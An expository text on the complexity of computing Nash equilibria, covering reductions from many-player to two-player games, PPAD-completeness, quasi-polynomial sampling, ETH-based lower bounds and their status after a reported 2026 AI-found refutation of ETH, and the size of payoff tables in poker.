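Two representatives aren't enough to multiply two inputs' probabilities. If player 1 represents both inputs, player 1 never picks both at once, so no payoff can depend on whether both play 1. Sums still work, because player 2 can get a payoff of 1 whenever player 1 picks strategy 1 for either input. The expected payoff is then the sum of the two probabilities.

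Chen and Deng's nine gadgets set constants, scale, copy, add, subtract and compare numbers, and perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. The AND gadget doesn't have to multiply its inputs, because each input is supposed to be either zero or the total probability given to a network player. If each representative stands for 100 network players, that total is about 0.01, and the gadget checks whether the sum of its inputs is above 0.015.

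These operations are enough to simulate a circuit that defines a certain kind of Brouwer fixed-point problem, so Chen and Deng reduced that problem directly to a two-player game. A comparison gives an arbitrary result when its inputs are nearly equal. The game therefore computes the circuit's answer at 41³ = 68,921 nearby points and takes the average, so that a few bad points do not matter.

This reduction turns the n-player game into a search for the end of a path in a large graph, then into a fixed-point problem, and then into a two-player game. The strategies of the two-player game have no simple relation to those of the original players.

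### The direct route

Feige and Talgam-Cohen published a direct reduction in 2010. It converts the original game into a polymatrix game, then converts that into a two-player game. Every pure strategy of every original player corresponds to a pure strategy of one of the two new players, so a program can recover an original player's mixed strategy by dividing the probabilities of the corresponding strategies by their sum.

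The first step removes the products of probabilities from the players' expected payoffs. A player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the others' combined choices, so the reduction adds a mediator for each player and each combination of the others' pure strategies. Each mediator has two strategies, 0 and 1, and should play 1 with the probability of its combination. The original players then get payoffs only from two-player games with the mediators, which makes the game polymatrix.

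In the In/Out game, each of the three players has four mediators, one for each combination of the two rivals' choices, which makes 12 mediators in total. If the rivals enter with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, the player's four mediators should play 1 with probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12.

Setting a mediator's probability requires a multiplication gadget made only of two-player payoffs. Feige and Talgam-Cohen's first version counts squares in a grid:

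1. For each input, threshold players represent evenly spaced levels, such as 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. Each gets a fixed payoff equal to the level for playing 0, and for playing 1 gets 1 when the input player plays 1. A threshold player therefore plays 1 if the input probability is above the level.
2. For each pair of levels, an AND player gets 3/4 for playing 0, and for playing 1 gets 1/2 for each of the two threshold players who plays 1. The AND player therefore plays 1 if both thresholds are exceeded.
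3. A final gadget adds up the AND players' probabilities and multiplies the sum by the area of one square.

With eight levels, 0.6 exceeds four of them and 0.7 exceeds five, so 20 of the 64 AND players play 1. The computed product is 20/64, or about 0.31, instead of 0.42. With 1,000 levels the error is at most about 0.006, but each product then needs a million AND players.

A second version uses binary digits, so the number of added players grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. Extracting a digit fails when the input is too close to a point where the digit changes, so this gadget multiplies three times, with slightly shifted copies of the input, and takes the median of the results. At most one copy can be too close to such a point, so the median is always nearly right.

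### Two players for everyone

The second step turns the polymatrix game into a two-player game between a leader and an imitator, who each choose from all the pure strategies of all the polymatrix players. As in McLennan and Tourky's imitation games, the imitator gets 1 for matching the leader. If the two choose strategies of different polymatrix players, the leader gets what its strategy would earn against the imitator's in the polymatrix game. If they choose strategies of the same polymatrix player, the leader gets a large penalty.

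In the coin game from the last section, player 1 wants to match player 3, player 2 wants to match player 1, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. This game is already polymatrix, so it needs no mediators. The leader picks the row. With a penalty of 100, the leader's payoffs are as follows, where 1H means that player 1 chooses heads.

| | 1H | 1T | 2H | 2T | 3H | 3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
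| 1H | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1T | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2H | 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2T | 0 | 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 3T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The penalty and the imitation together create a game like Matching Pennies. The leader avoids the polymatrix players whom the imitator chooses most often, and the imitator uses only strategies that the leader uses. The imitator therefore chooses each of the three players with probability 1/3 in equilibrium.

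The imitator's choices between heads and tails then follow from the coin game. Suppose the imitator played 1H more often than 1T. The leader would get more from 3T than from 3H and would never play 3H, so the imitator would not play it either. But then the leader would get more from 1T than from 1H, and the imitator would stop playing 1H, a contradiction. The same kind of argument applies to player 3. The imitator therefore plays 1H, 1T, 3H and 3T with probability 1/6 each and splits the remaining 1/3 between 2H and 2T in any way. Multiplying by 3 gives all the equilibria of the coin game, in which players 1 and 3 choose heads half the time and player 2 does anything.

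The weights are exactly equal here because the game is symmetric. In general they differ by up to about one divided by the penalty, so the penalty has to be very large.

### How the errors grow

Both steps introduce errors, so the program has to solve each new game more accurately than the one before. Suppose we want an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1 of a three-player game in which each player has two strategies and payoffs are between 0 and 1.

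In the polymatrix game, the errors of the mediators add up to an error of at most δ in the payoff of each strategy. A player who compares two strategies can therefore misjudge the difference by 2δ, in addition to the tolerance of the polymatrix game itself. To keep the total below 0.1, Feige and Talgam-Cohen's formula for the counting gadget sets the tolerance at 0.1/684, or about 0.00015. Their formulas then give these sizes:

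| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Levels for each input of a product | 2,280 |
| AND players for each product | 5.2 million |
| Players in the polymatrix game | 62 million |
| Strategies of each player in the two-player game | 125 million |
| Penalty | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Tolerance of the two-player game, after rescaling its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

These figures come from the bounds in the proof, so a less accurate solution might be good enough in a particular game. An exact method such as Lemke–Howson meets any tolerance but would have to work with a table of this size.

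The binary gadget is much smaller. It needs a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶ in the polymatrix game, but the number of players it uses for each product is proportional to the number of binary digits, which is about ten. The proof that the whole reduction takes polynomial time depends on this version.

The direct reduction is also weaker than the indirect one in that it needs an exponentially small error in the two-player game to guarantee an exponentially small error in the n-player game. The indirect reduction, through the chain of fixed-point problems, needs only a polynomially small error in the two-player game. Feige and Talgam-Cohen leave matching the indirect result with a direct reduction as an open problem.

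Some loss of accuracy is probably unavoidable. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2015) proves that for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of a polymatrix game with many players is PPAD-complete, even if each player has only two strategies and interacts with at most three others. For two-player games, a known algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium for any constant ε in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. Rubinstein therefore does not expect a polynomial reduction from the many-player problem to the two-player problem that keeps ε constant.

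### A test of the direct route

Wright, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Linear Solvers for Nonlinear Games*, asked whether the reduction could make fast methods for linear problems useful for games with many players. They generated 160 games with random payoffs and two strategies per player, ten for each number of players from 3 to 18. They converted each game into a polymatrix game with Feige and Talgam-Cohen's first step and solved the result with Howson's algorithm, so they didn't need the second step.

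The experiments used the counting gadget with four levels and then with eight, because it needs fewer players than the binary gadget at such low accuracy. The baseline was Gambit's version of the global Newton method, run on the original games.

| Method | Games solved out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Global Newton method on the original game | 157 |
| Reduction with four levels, then Howson's algorithm | 40 |
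| Reduction with eight levels, then Howson's algorithm | 30 |

The other runs with the reduction ran out of time or memory. The successful ones took orders of magnitude longer than the global Newton method and gave rough answers. With four levels, the gadget computes the product of 0.6 and 0.7 as 0.25 instead of 0.42. Feige and Talgam-Cohen's bound on the error of a single product is 1.58 for four levels and 0.79 for eight, so it guarantees almost nothing about a product between 0 and 1.

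The slowness comes mainly from the number of mediators. A game with n players and k strategies each needs n·kⁿ⁻¹ of them. With two strategies each, that is 12 mediators for three players and 2,359,296 for 18. In the 18-player game, each mediator multiplies 17 probabilities, which takes 16 product gadgets, and a gadget with four levels has 26 players. If every mediator has its own gadgets, the polymatrix game has about 980 million players.

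The mediators alone have 4.7 million strategies. A matrix with a row and a column for each of them has 22 trillion entries, although most are zero. The global Newton method needs to track only 36 probabilities for the same game.

The reduction is still polynomial in the size of the original game's payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With 18 players, the table contains 18 × 2¹⁸ payoffs, or about 4.7 million, so there is one mediator for every two payoffs.

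Wright and colleagues point out that Feige and Talgam-Cohen did not aim to make their reduction compact, and name a more compact direct reduction as an open problem. They also suggest starting from games with a shorter description than the full payoff table. An indirect reduction for such games has existed since 2006.

Later reductions have mostly been used to prove that problems are hard. For example, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) also ends by reducing a polymatrix game to a two-player game. The polymatrix players are split into two sides, and each plays only against the other side. Payoffs are divided by the number of players on the opposing side so that no player's total exceeds 1.

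## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium, whatever the method?

Lemke–Howson and support enumeration are both very slow on the games of Savani and von Stengel, but a cleverer method might solve them quickly. Complexity theorists cannot examine every possible method, so they compare problems. If a fast method for finding equilibria would also quickly solve many other problems that no one has learned to solve quickly in decades of work, it probably does not exist. Theorists make these comparisons with reductions like those in the last section.

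### Finding the end of a line

In 1994 Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed", around a problem called End of the Line. The problem concerns a directed graph whose nodes are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The input is two short programs instead of a list of connections. One returns a node's successor and the other returns its predecessor. An arrow runs from u to v if the first program returns v when given u and the second returns u when given v.

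Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of lines, loops and isolated nodes. The node 00…0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other node that has exactly one arrow.

With three bits there are eight nodes, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the arrows form two lines, 0 → 5 → 3 → 6 and 1 → 4, and a loop between 2 and 7. The correct answers are 6, 1 and 4. An answer always exists, because node 0 is one end of a line and every line has two ends. Checking an answer takes a few runs of the two programs. Finding one by walking from node 0 may take 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 100 is about 4 × 10¹³ years at a billion steps per second.

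A Lemke–Howson path has the same form. In a 20 × 20 game, each polytope has 40 inequalities, and a corner is fixed by which of them hold with equality, so a string of 80 bits can encode a pair of corners. Strings that encode no pair, or a pair that lacks some label other than the dropped one, are isolated nodes. A pivot leads from one node to the next, the pair of origins is the starting node, and the Nash equilibria are the other ends. The determinant signs used to define the index give the arrows their direction. At any pair on a path, the program can compute the sign and determine which neighbour comes next without knowing the earlier steps.

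Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is therefore a problem in PPAD. Chen and Deng's reduction turns any End of the Line problem into a bimatrix game of polynomial size, and any equilibrium of that game gives an end of a line. Finding an equilibrium is thus PPAD-complete, so a fast method for bimatrix games would also find approximate Brouwer fixed points and market-clearing prices in several economic models.

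Nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. There are two kinds of evidence that it does. A deterministic method that can only run the two programs, without reading their code, may need a number of runs proportional to 2ⁿ, because an adversary can keep extending the line through nodes the method has not yet checked. A method that reads the code might do better, but Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang showed in 2021 that PPAD contains hard problems if learning with errors, a lattice problem that much of post-quantum cryptography relies on, takes close to exponential time.

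### Small errors and simple payoffs do not help

Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that the problem stays PPAD-complete even if it is enough to find an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/nᶜ, for any fixed positive c. With 1,000 strategies per player and c = 1, ε is 0.001. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

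The same theorem is evidence that adding a little random noise to hard games does not make them easy to solve. If each payoff changes at random by at most σ, an equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-equilibrium of the original, because the payoff a player gets and the payoff from any deviation each change by at most σ. A method that was fast on average after noise of size 1/nᶜ would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for the PPAD-complete problem.

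Restricting the payoffs to 0 and 1 does not make the problem easier either. Abbott, Kane and Valiant showed in 2005 that these win-lose games are as hard as general bimatrix games. A polynomial-time method exists if no row or column of either matrix has more than two 1s. But a 2026 result shows that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for inverse-polynomial ε when rows and columns can have up to three 1s.

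Such sparse games are hard to solve only when the allowed error is very small. If both players mix evenly over all n strategies, no row or column pays more than 3/n, so neither player can gain more than 3/n by deviating. For n = 1,000, this gives a 0.003-equilibrium without any computation.

### Why NP-completeness does not fit

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. Its standard hard problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Whether a game has an equilibrium is not a useful question of this kind, because the answer is always yes.

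Nimrod Megiddo gave an argument that finding an equilibrium is unlikely to be as hard as SAT. Suppose a reduction turned every formula into a bimatrix game, and turned every equilibrium of that game back into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict "unsatisfiable". If a formula had no satisfying assignment, any equilibrium of its game would be a short proof of that fact, because a sceptic could build the game, check the equilibrium and translate it. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and few complexity theorists believe the two are equal.

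The obstacle disappears when the question is about a particular kind of equilibrium, which may not exist. Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results come from a single game that they build from a formula. Take a formula with n variables, written as a list of clauses that must all hold, where a clause is an "or" of literals and a literal is a variable or its negation. Both players choose from the same list, which has one strategy for each literal, each variable and each clause, plus one called Default. A player's payoff depends on the two choices as follows:

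| Own choice | Against a literal | Against a variable or clause | Against Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | n − 1, but n − 4 if the two are opposites | n − 4 | 0 |
| Variable | n, but 0 if the literal is about that variable | n − 4 | 0 |
| Clause | n, but 0 if the clause contains the literal | n − 4 | 0 |
| Default | n − 1 | n − 1 | A tiny positive amount |

Both players choosing Default is always an equilibrium, since every other strategy has payoff 0 against it. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, there is another equilibrium, in which each player chooses uniformly at random among the n literals that the assignment makes true.

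The formula "a or b" shows why. If a is true and b is false, each player plays the literals a and not-b with probability 1/2 each and gets 1. Switching to the strategy for variable a gives 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1. The clause strategy also averages 1, because the clause contains a but not not-b, and Default gives 1 too, so neither player gains by switching. If both variables are false, the players mix not-a and not-b, the clause contains neither, and switching to the clause strategy gives 2. Players thus gain by switching to a clause strategy when the assignment violates that clause, and to a variable strategy when their mix leaves that variable out.

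Conitzer and Sandholm turn a Boolean formula into a game. They prove that the game always has one equilibrium, plus one more for each assignment that satisfies the formula, and no others. Deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, and counting equilibria is as hard as counting satisfying assignments. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is also NP-hard. With 100 variables, each player gets 99 in an equilibrium that comes from a satisfying assignment and almost nothing in the one that always exists, so even a rough estimate of the highest total payoff would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

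These results imply that the tasks have no fast algorithm unless P = NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

### Exact equilibria with three players

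Exact equilibria of games with three or more players may have irrational probabilities, so PPAD does not cover them. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP to cover them. It contains the problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function that maps a simple region to itself and uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's adjustment rule is such a function. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for three players, and hence for any larger number. If the function may multiply unknowns only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD. This matches the difference between the equilibrium equations, which are linear for two players and polynomial for three or more.

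A computer cannot print an irrational number, so the practical task is to find a point close to an exact equilibrium. This is stricter than finding an ε-equilibrium with small ε. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that computing just one probability of some exact equilibrium, to within any constant error below 1/2, is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots is larger than a given whole number. Such comparisons are difficult when the values are nearly equal, as with √10 + √11 ≈ 6.47890 and √5 + √18 ≈ 6.47871. No known bound on the number of digits needed is small enough to make the comparison fast, or even to place it in NP.

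In a game with three or more players, an ε-equilibrium can be far from any exact equilibrium even when ε is tiny, because the game can multiply probabilities repeatedly. Twenty successive squarings turn 1/2 into about 10^(−315,653), and a game needs only a few strategies for each squaring. A player whose choice depends on a payoff difference that small loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly, but the wrong choice may push other players' probabilities from one extreme to the other. In a two-player game, an ε with polynomially many digits is small enough for a program to recover an exact equilibrium from an ε-equilibrium.

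Deciding whether a two-player game has a second equilibrium, one that gives every player at least a certain payoff, or one that uses a certain set of strategies is NP-hard. With three players, these questions are complete for the existential theory of the reals. Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod proved this in 2015, building on work by Schaefer and Štefankovič. The class consists of problems that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

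### Why supports of size log n are enough for constant ε

Everything changes if ε stays constant while the game grows. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003, in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies*, that every n × n bimatrix game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most about (log n)/ε² strategies. The proof is short. It starts from an exact equilibrium (x, y), which Nash's theorem supplies, and imitates it by sampling:

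1. Draw k rows at random according to x and let player 1 mix evenly over the draws. A row that comes up twice gets double weight. Do the same for player 2 with k columns drawn from y.
2. Fix one row. Against player 2's new strategy, its payoff is the average of k independent draws between 0 and 1, and the expected value of that average is the row's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average lands more than ε/2 above its expected value with probability at most e^(−kε²/2), and more than ε/2 below it with the same small probability.
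3. There are n rows and n columns, and each can miss in two directions. The chance that any of them misses is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2), which is less than 1 if k is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε².
4. So some outcome of the draws has no misses. In that outcome no row pays more than u + ε/2, where u is player 1's equilibrium payoff. Every row that player 1 uses was in the support of x, so it paid exactly u before and pays at least u − ε/2 now. Player 1 can gain at most ε by deviating, and the same holds for player 2.

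Because x and y exist, a program can find an ε-equilibrium without computing them, by testing every pair of evenly weighted samples of size k. There are at most n^(2k) pairs, so for any constant ε the search takes n^(O(log n)) time, which is quasi-polynomial. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The sampled strategies also give each player a payoff within ε/2 of the payoff from x and y, so the same search can find an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff nearly matches that of the best exact equilibrium.

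This method is hopeless in practice. At ε = 0.1, the formula requires 3,041 draws per player when each has a million strategies. When each has a thousand, it requires 1,659, which is more than the number of strategies. Even at ε = 1/2, a thousand strategies require 67 draws per player, which gives roughly 10²¹⁵ pairs of samples to check. The simple method of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reaches the same ε by examining only two rows and one column.

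That simple method cannot be improved much. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi showed in 2007 that in some games, every ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2 needs supports of size about log n. The polynomial-time methods that reach a smaller ε, down to Li and Li's 0.30954, use linear programs to find mixtures over many strategies. For the stricter ε-well-supported equilibria, a 2023 method by Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis guarantees an ε of 1/2 plus an arbitrarily small amount.

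### Is quasi-polynomial time the best possible?

The sampling search finds an ε-equilibrium for constant ε in n^(O(log n)) time, and PPAD-completeness cannot explain the gap between this and polynomial time. If the problem were PPAD-complete, the sampling search would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, which would be far more surprising than a polynomial-time algorithm for constant ε. A lower bound therefore needs an assumption about exact running times.

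The usual assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals per clause, takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. Braverman, Kun Ko and Weinstein used it in 2015 to prove a lower bound on the time needed to find ε-equilibria with a high total payoff.

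Their game relies on the birthday paradox. Suppose the formula has 10,000 items to check. Player 1 picks a group of 100 items and states values for all of them, and player 2 does the same. Two random groups of 100 out of 10,000 share at least one item with a probability of about 64 per cent, so the payoffs can reward the players for agreeing often enough to make lying expensive. There are about 2⁸⁰³ possible groups and 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign true or false to the items in each, so a player has about 2⁹⁰³ strategies, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign values to all the items. (The formula first goes through a transformation that makes sure an unsatisfiable one violates many clauses, whatever the assignment.)

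In general, a formula with n variables becomes a game with N = 2^(Õ(√n)) strategies per player, where the tilde hides powers of log n. The game has an ε-equilibrium with high total payoff only if the formula is satisfiable. Since (log N)² is about n, an N^(o(log N))-time algorithm would, up to those logarithmic factors, solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) time and refute ETH. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani later extended this lower bound to every ε below 1/8.

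Without the demand for a high payoff, the players need not cooperate in any check, and SAT is the wrong starting point for the reason Megiddo gave. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) starts from End of the Line instead. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, under which finding an end takes time at least 2^(s/(log s)ᶜ) for some constant c, where s is the total size of the two programs. Under this assumption, for some constant ε > 0, any method needs n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) time to find an ε-equilibrium of an n × n game. This exponent matches that of the sampling search up to the o(1) term.

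The ε in this theorem is a very small constant whose value the proof does not specify. For values of ε between that constant and 0.30954, no polynomial-time method is known, and no lower bound rules one out.

### What remains after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved ETH, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic then released its own disproof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Simpler proofs followed. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that one of them, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, takes 18 pages and uses only elementary tools.

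The lower bounds for ε-equilibria with high total payoff have thus lost their assumption. They have not become false. How much of the evidence survives depends on how fast the new algorithm is. Fortnow gives the figure in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)).

A polynomial-time method for finding high-payoff ε-equilibria would solve 3-SAT in 2^(Õ(√n)) time, because the game built from the 3-SAT formula has 2^(Õ(√n)) strategies. The two exponents in the table are very far apart, though the table omits constants and, for √n, logarithmic factors.

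| Number of variables n | Exponent of the new algorithm | Exponent √n |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | n | n/2⁸ |
| 2⁶⁴ | 3n/4 | n/2³² |
| 2²⁵⁶ | n/2 | n/2¹²⁸ |

With the real constants, the algorithm saves time only on much larger formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that it is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A formula large enough for it to save time would not fit on any computer.

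A weaker assumption, which the new algorithm does not contradict, gives nearly the same lower bound as before. Suppose that 3-SAT takes 2^(n^(1−o(1))) time. This allows an exponent slightly smaller than n, such as the new algorithm's, but not n^0.99. The birthday game then shows that finding high-payoff ε-equilibria takes N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) time, which has the same form as Rubinstein's bound. It is unclear whether the weaker assumption deserves trust, since a hypothesis that most of the field had relied on for a quarter of a century was refuted in a week. But Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, and that its exponent is far from the n^(o(1)) that fast algorithms for all of NP would require.

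The hypothesis for PPAD is a separate statement, but the new SAT algorithm bears on it because End of the Line can be written as a 3-SAT formula. The formula has one variable for each bit of the unknown node and one for each elementary step of the two programs. A few clauses force each step to be computed correctly, and the last clauses require the node to have exactly one arrow and to differ from 00…0. If the programs have total size s, the number of variables is proportional to s. The formula is always satisfiable, and a program can find a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time and using the SAT algorithm to check that the formula is still satisfiable.

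OpenAI's algorithm therefore solves End of the Line in 2^(O(s·log log s/√log s)) time. This refutes the strict hypothesis for PPAD, which sets a lower bound of 2^(cs) for a constant c. It doesn't refute Rubinstein's version, which allows the exponent to be smaller than s by a power of log s, because the new algorithm saves less than a factor of √log s. His lower bound for two-player games therefore still holds under his hypothesis, although the gap between that hypothesis and the best known algorithm is now slightly smaller. A SAT algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 would refute his hypothesis.

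### A PCP theorem for PPAD

Rubinstein's proof uses ideas from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a central result about NP. In one form of the theorem, it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. Finding an assignment that satisfies nearly all the clauses is therefore as hard as finding one that satisfies them all.

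In 2016 Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed a counterpart of the PCP theorem for PPAD, known as the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. It concerns games with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. They conjectured that, for some constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-complete to find strategies in which all but a small fraction δ of the players are within ε of a best response. This is stronger than Rubinstein's earlier theorem on polymatrix games, where every player must be close to a best response.

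How much the translation enlarges the problem also matters. If it squared the size, a hypothesis about End of the Line with programs of size s would imply hardness only for games with s² players, and the birthday construction, which takes a square root, would gain nothing. A quasilinear translation enlarges the problem only by a factor polynomial in log s, so almost the whole lower bound carries over. With such a translation, Babichenko and his colleagues could derive the quasi-polynomial lower bound for two-player games from ETH for PPAD by a fairly direct birthday argument. Rubinstein later proved the bound without the conjecture, using a much more intricate argument.

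The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a manuscript titled *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD* among those OpenAI released in October 2026. A theorem of the conjectured kind would give a second proof of the two-player bound. The bound would still be conditional, because a reduction between problems in PPAD cannot show that any of them is hard. The theorem also could not make the two-player problem PPAD-complete for constant ε, because the sampling search solves that problem in quasi-polynomial time. It would matter more for games with many players and for markets, where no quasi-polynomial search is known.

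Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, studied markets in which buyers spend fixed budgets on goods and each must receive a bundle worth at least 1 − δ times as much as the best one they could afford. They proved that, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant δ, even when all budgets are equal.

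## Why does the payoff table become too large to use?

The exact methods for small games all start from the payoff table, and complexity theorists measure running time against the table's size. But in a game with many players or many moves, the table is too large to write down.

If each of n players has m strategies, the payoff table has mⁿ cells. Each cell holds one payoff per player, so the table holds n·mⁿ payoffs.

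| Players | Strategies per player | Payoffs in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 million |
| 10 | 10 | 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 2 | 21 million |
| 20 | 10 | 2 × 10²¹ |

The table for ten players with ten strategies each takes 800 gigabytes at eight bytes per payoff. For twenty such players, it would take 16 billion terabytes.

### Many players or many moves

Each extra player multiplies the number of cells by m. Having many moves can also make the table too large to use, even with only two players. Game theorists call a decision point an information set because it groups all the positions that a player cannot tell apart. For example, a poker player who holds a Queen and faces a bet is at the same information set whatever card the opponent holds. A pure strategy names an action for every information set, so a player with k information sets and two actions at each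 has 2ᵏ pure strategies.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2008), in *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments*, studied the last stage of a poker tournament and allowed players only to bet everything or fold. Texas hold'em has 169 strategically different starting hands, so the player who acts first has 169 information sets and 2¹⁶⁹ (about 7.5 × 10⁵⁰) pure strategies. The second player has 338 information sets and the third has 507.

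### Kuhn poker as a table

Two-player Kuhn poker, a running example in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013), is small enough to count in full. The deck has three cards, and each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Player 1 then checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets, and player 1 must fold or call if player 2 bets.

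Each player can face two situations with each of three cards, so each has six information sets and 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. The table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, although the game tree has only 55 nodes. The game is zero-sum, so a linear program solves it quickly.

Three-player Kuhn poker uses a deck of four cards. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) lists four betting situations for each player. Player 1 acts at the start and may have to act again after player 3 bets, after player 2 bets and player 3 calls, or after player 2 bets and player 3 folds. Four cards and four situations give each player 16 information sets and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pure strategies. The three players together have 2⁴⁸ combinations of pure strategies, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, while the game tree has only 601 nodes.

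Many of these strategies are redundant. If player 1 bets a King at the start, player 1's plan for later situations with that card never matters, because the rules forbid raises. For each card, player 1 can either bet, or check and choose one of 2³ = 8 sets of answers to the three later situations, so only nine plans differ in effect. This leaves player 1 with 9⁴ = 6,561 strategies. The same reasoning leaves player 2 with 10⁴ = 10,000. Player 3 never acts twice in a hand and keeps all 65,536. The table still has 4.3 trillion cells and takes about 100 terabytes.

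Each cell is an average over the 24 possible deals. At a billion additions per second, a program would need three and a half days to fill the table before it could test its first supports or make its first pivot. Ganzfried's fastest run, which worked from the game tree, solved the whole game in less than a second. Even the reduced game that he solved in 2025 would have had a table of about 11 million cells.

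### Must a program read the whole table?

A program could avoid writing out the table if a few cells were enough to find an equilibrium. Theorists study this possibility by counting payoff queries, each of which specifies one strategy for every player and returns all the payoffs in that cell. They place no limit on computation between queries. With n players and two strategies each, 2ⁿ queries reveal the whole game.

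Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan proved in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) that a deterministic program needs exponentially many queries even to find an approximate correlated equilibrium, a stricter version of the coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the bound covers approximate Nash equilibria too. Programs that make random choices need only polynomially many queries to find an approximate correlated equilibrium.

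Randomness does not help in the same way with Nash equilibria. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε, even a randomised program needs 2^(cn) queries, for a constant c > 0, to find an ε-well-supported equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. Take a path along its edges that never visits a corner twice. A program that can only ask about single corners may need exponentially many questions to find the path's end.
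2. An older construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis turns the path into a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points all lie at the end of the path.
3. A game with 2n players represents f. One group of n players names the coordinates of a point x, and the other group names those of a point y. The first group does best by matching y and the second by matching f(x). In an approximate equilibrium, x is close to y and y is close to f(x), so x is nearly a fixed point.

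The constants in the theorem are poor. For players with two strategies, Babichenko proves an exponent of n/22,170, so the bound is only 2 for a game with 22,170 players. With 3,609 strategies per player and an ε of 0.00000005, the exponent improves to about n/6. The theorem rules out a method that always needs few queries, but it gives little information about a particular game with ten players.

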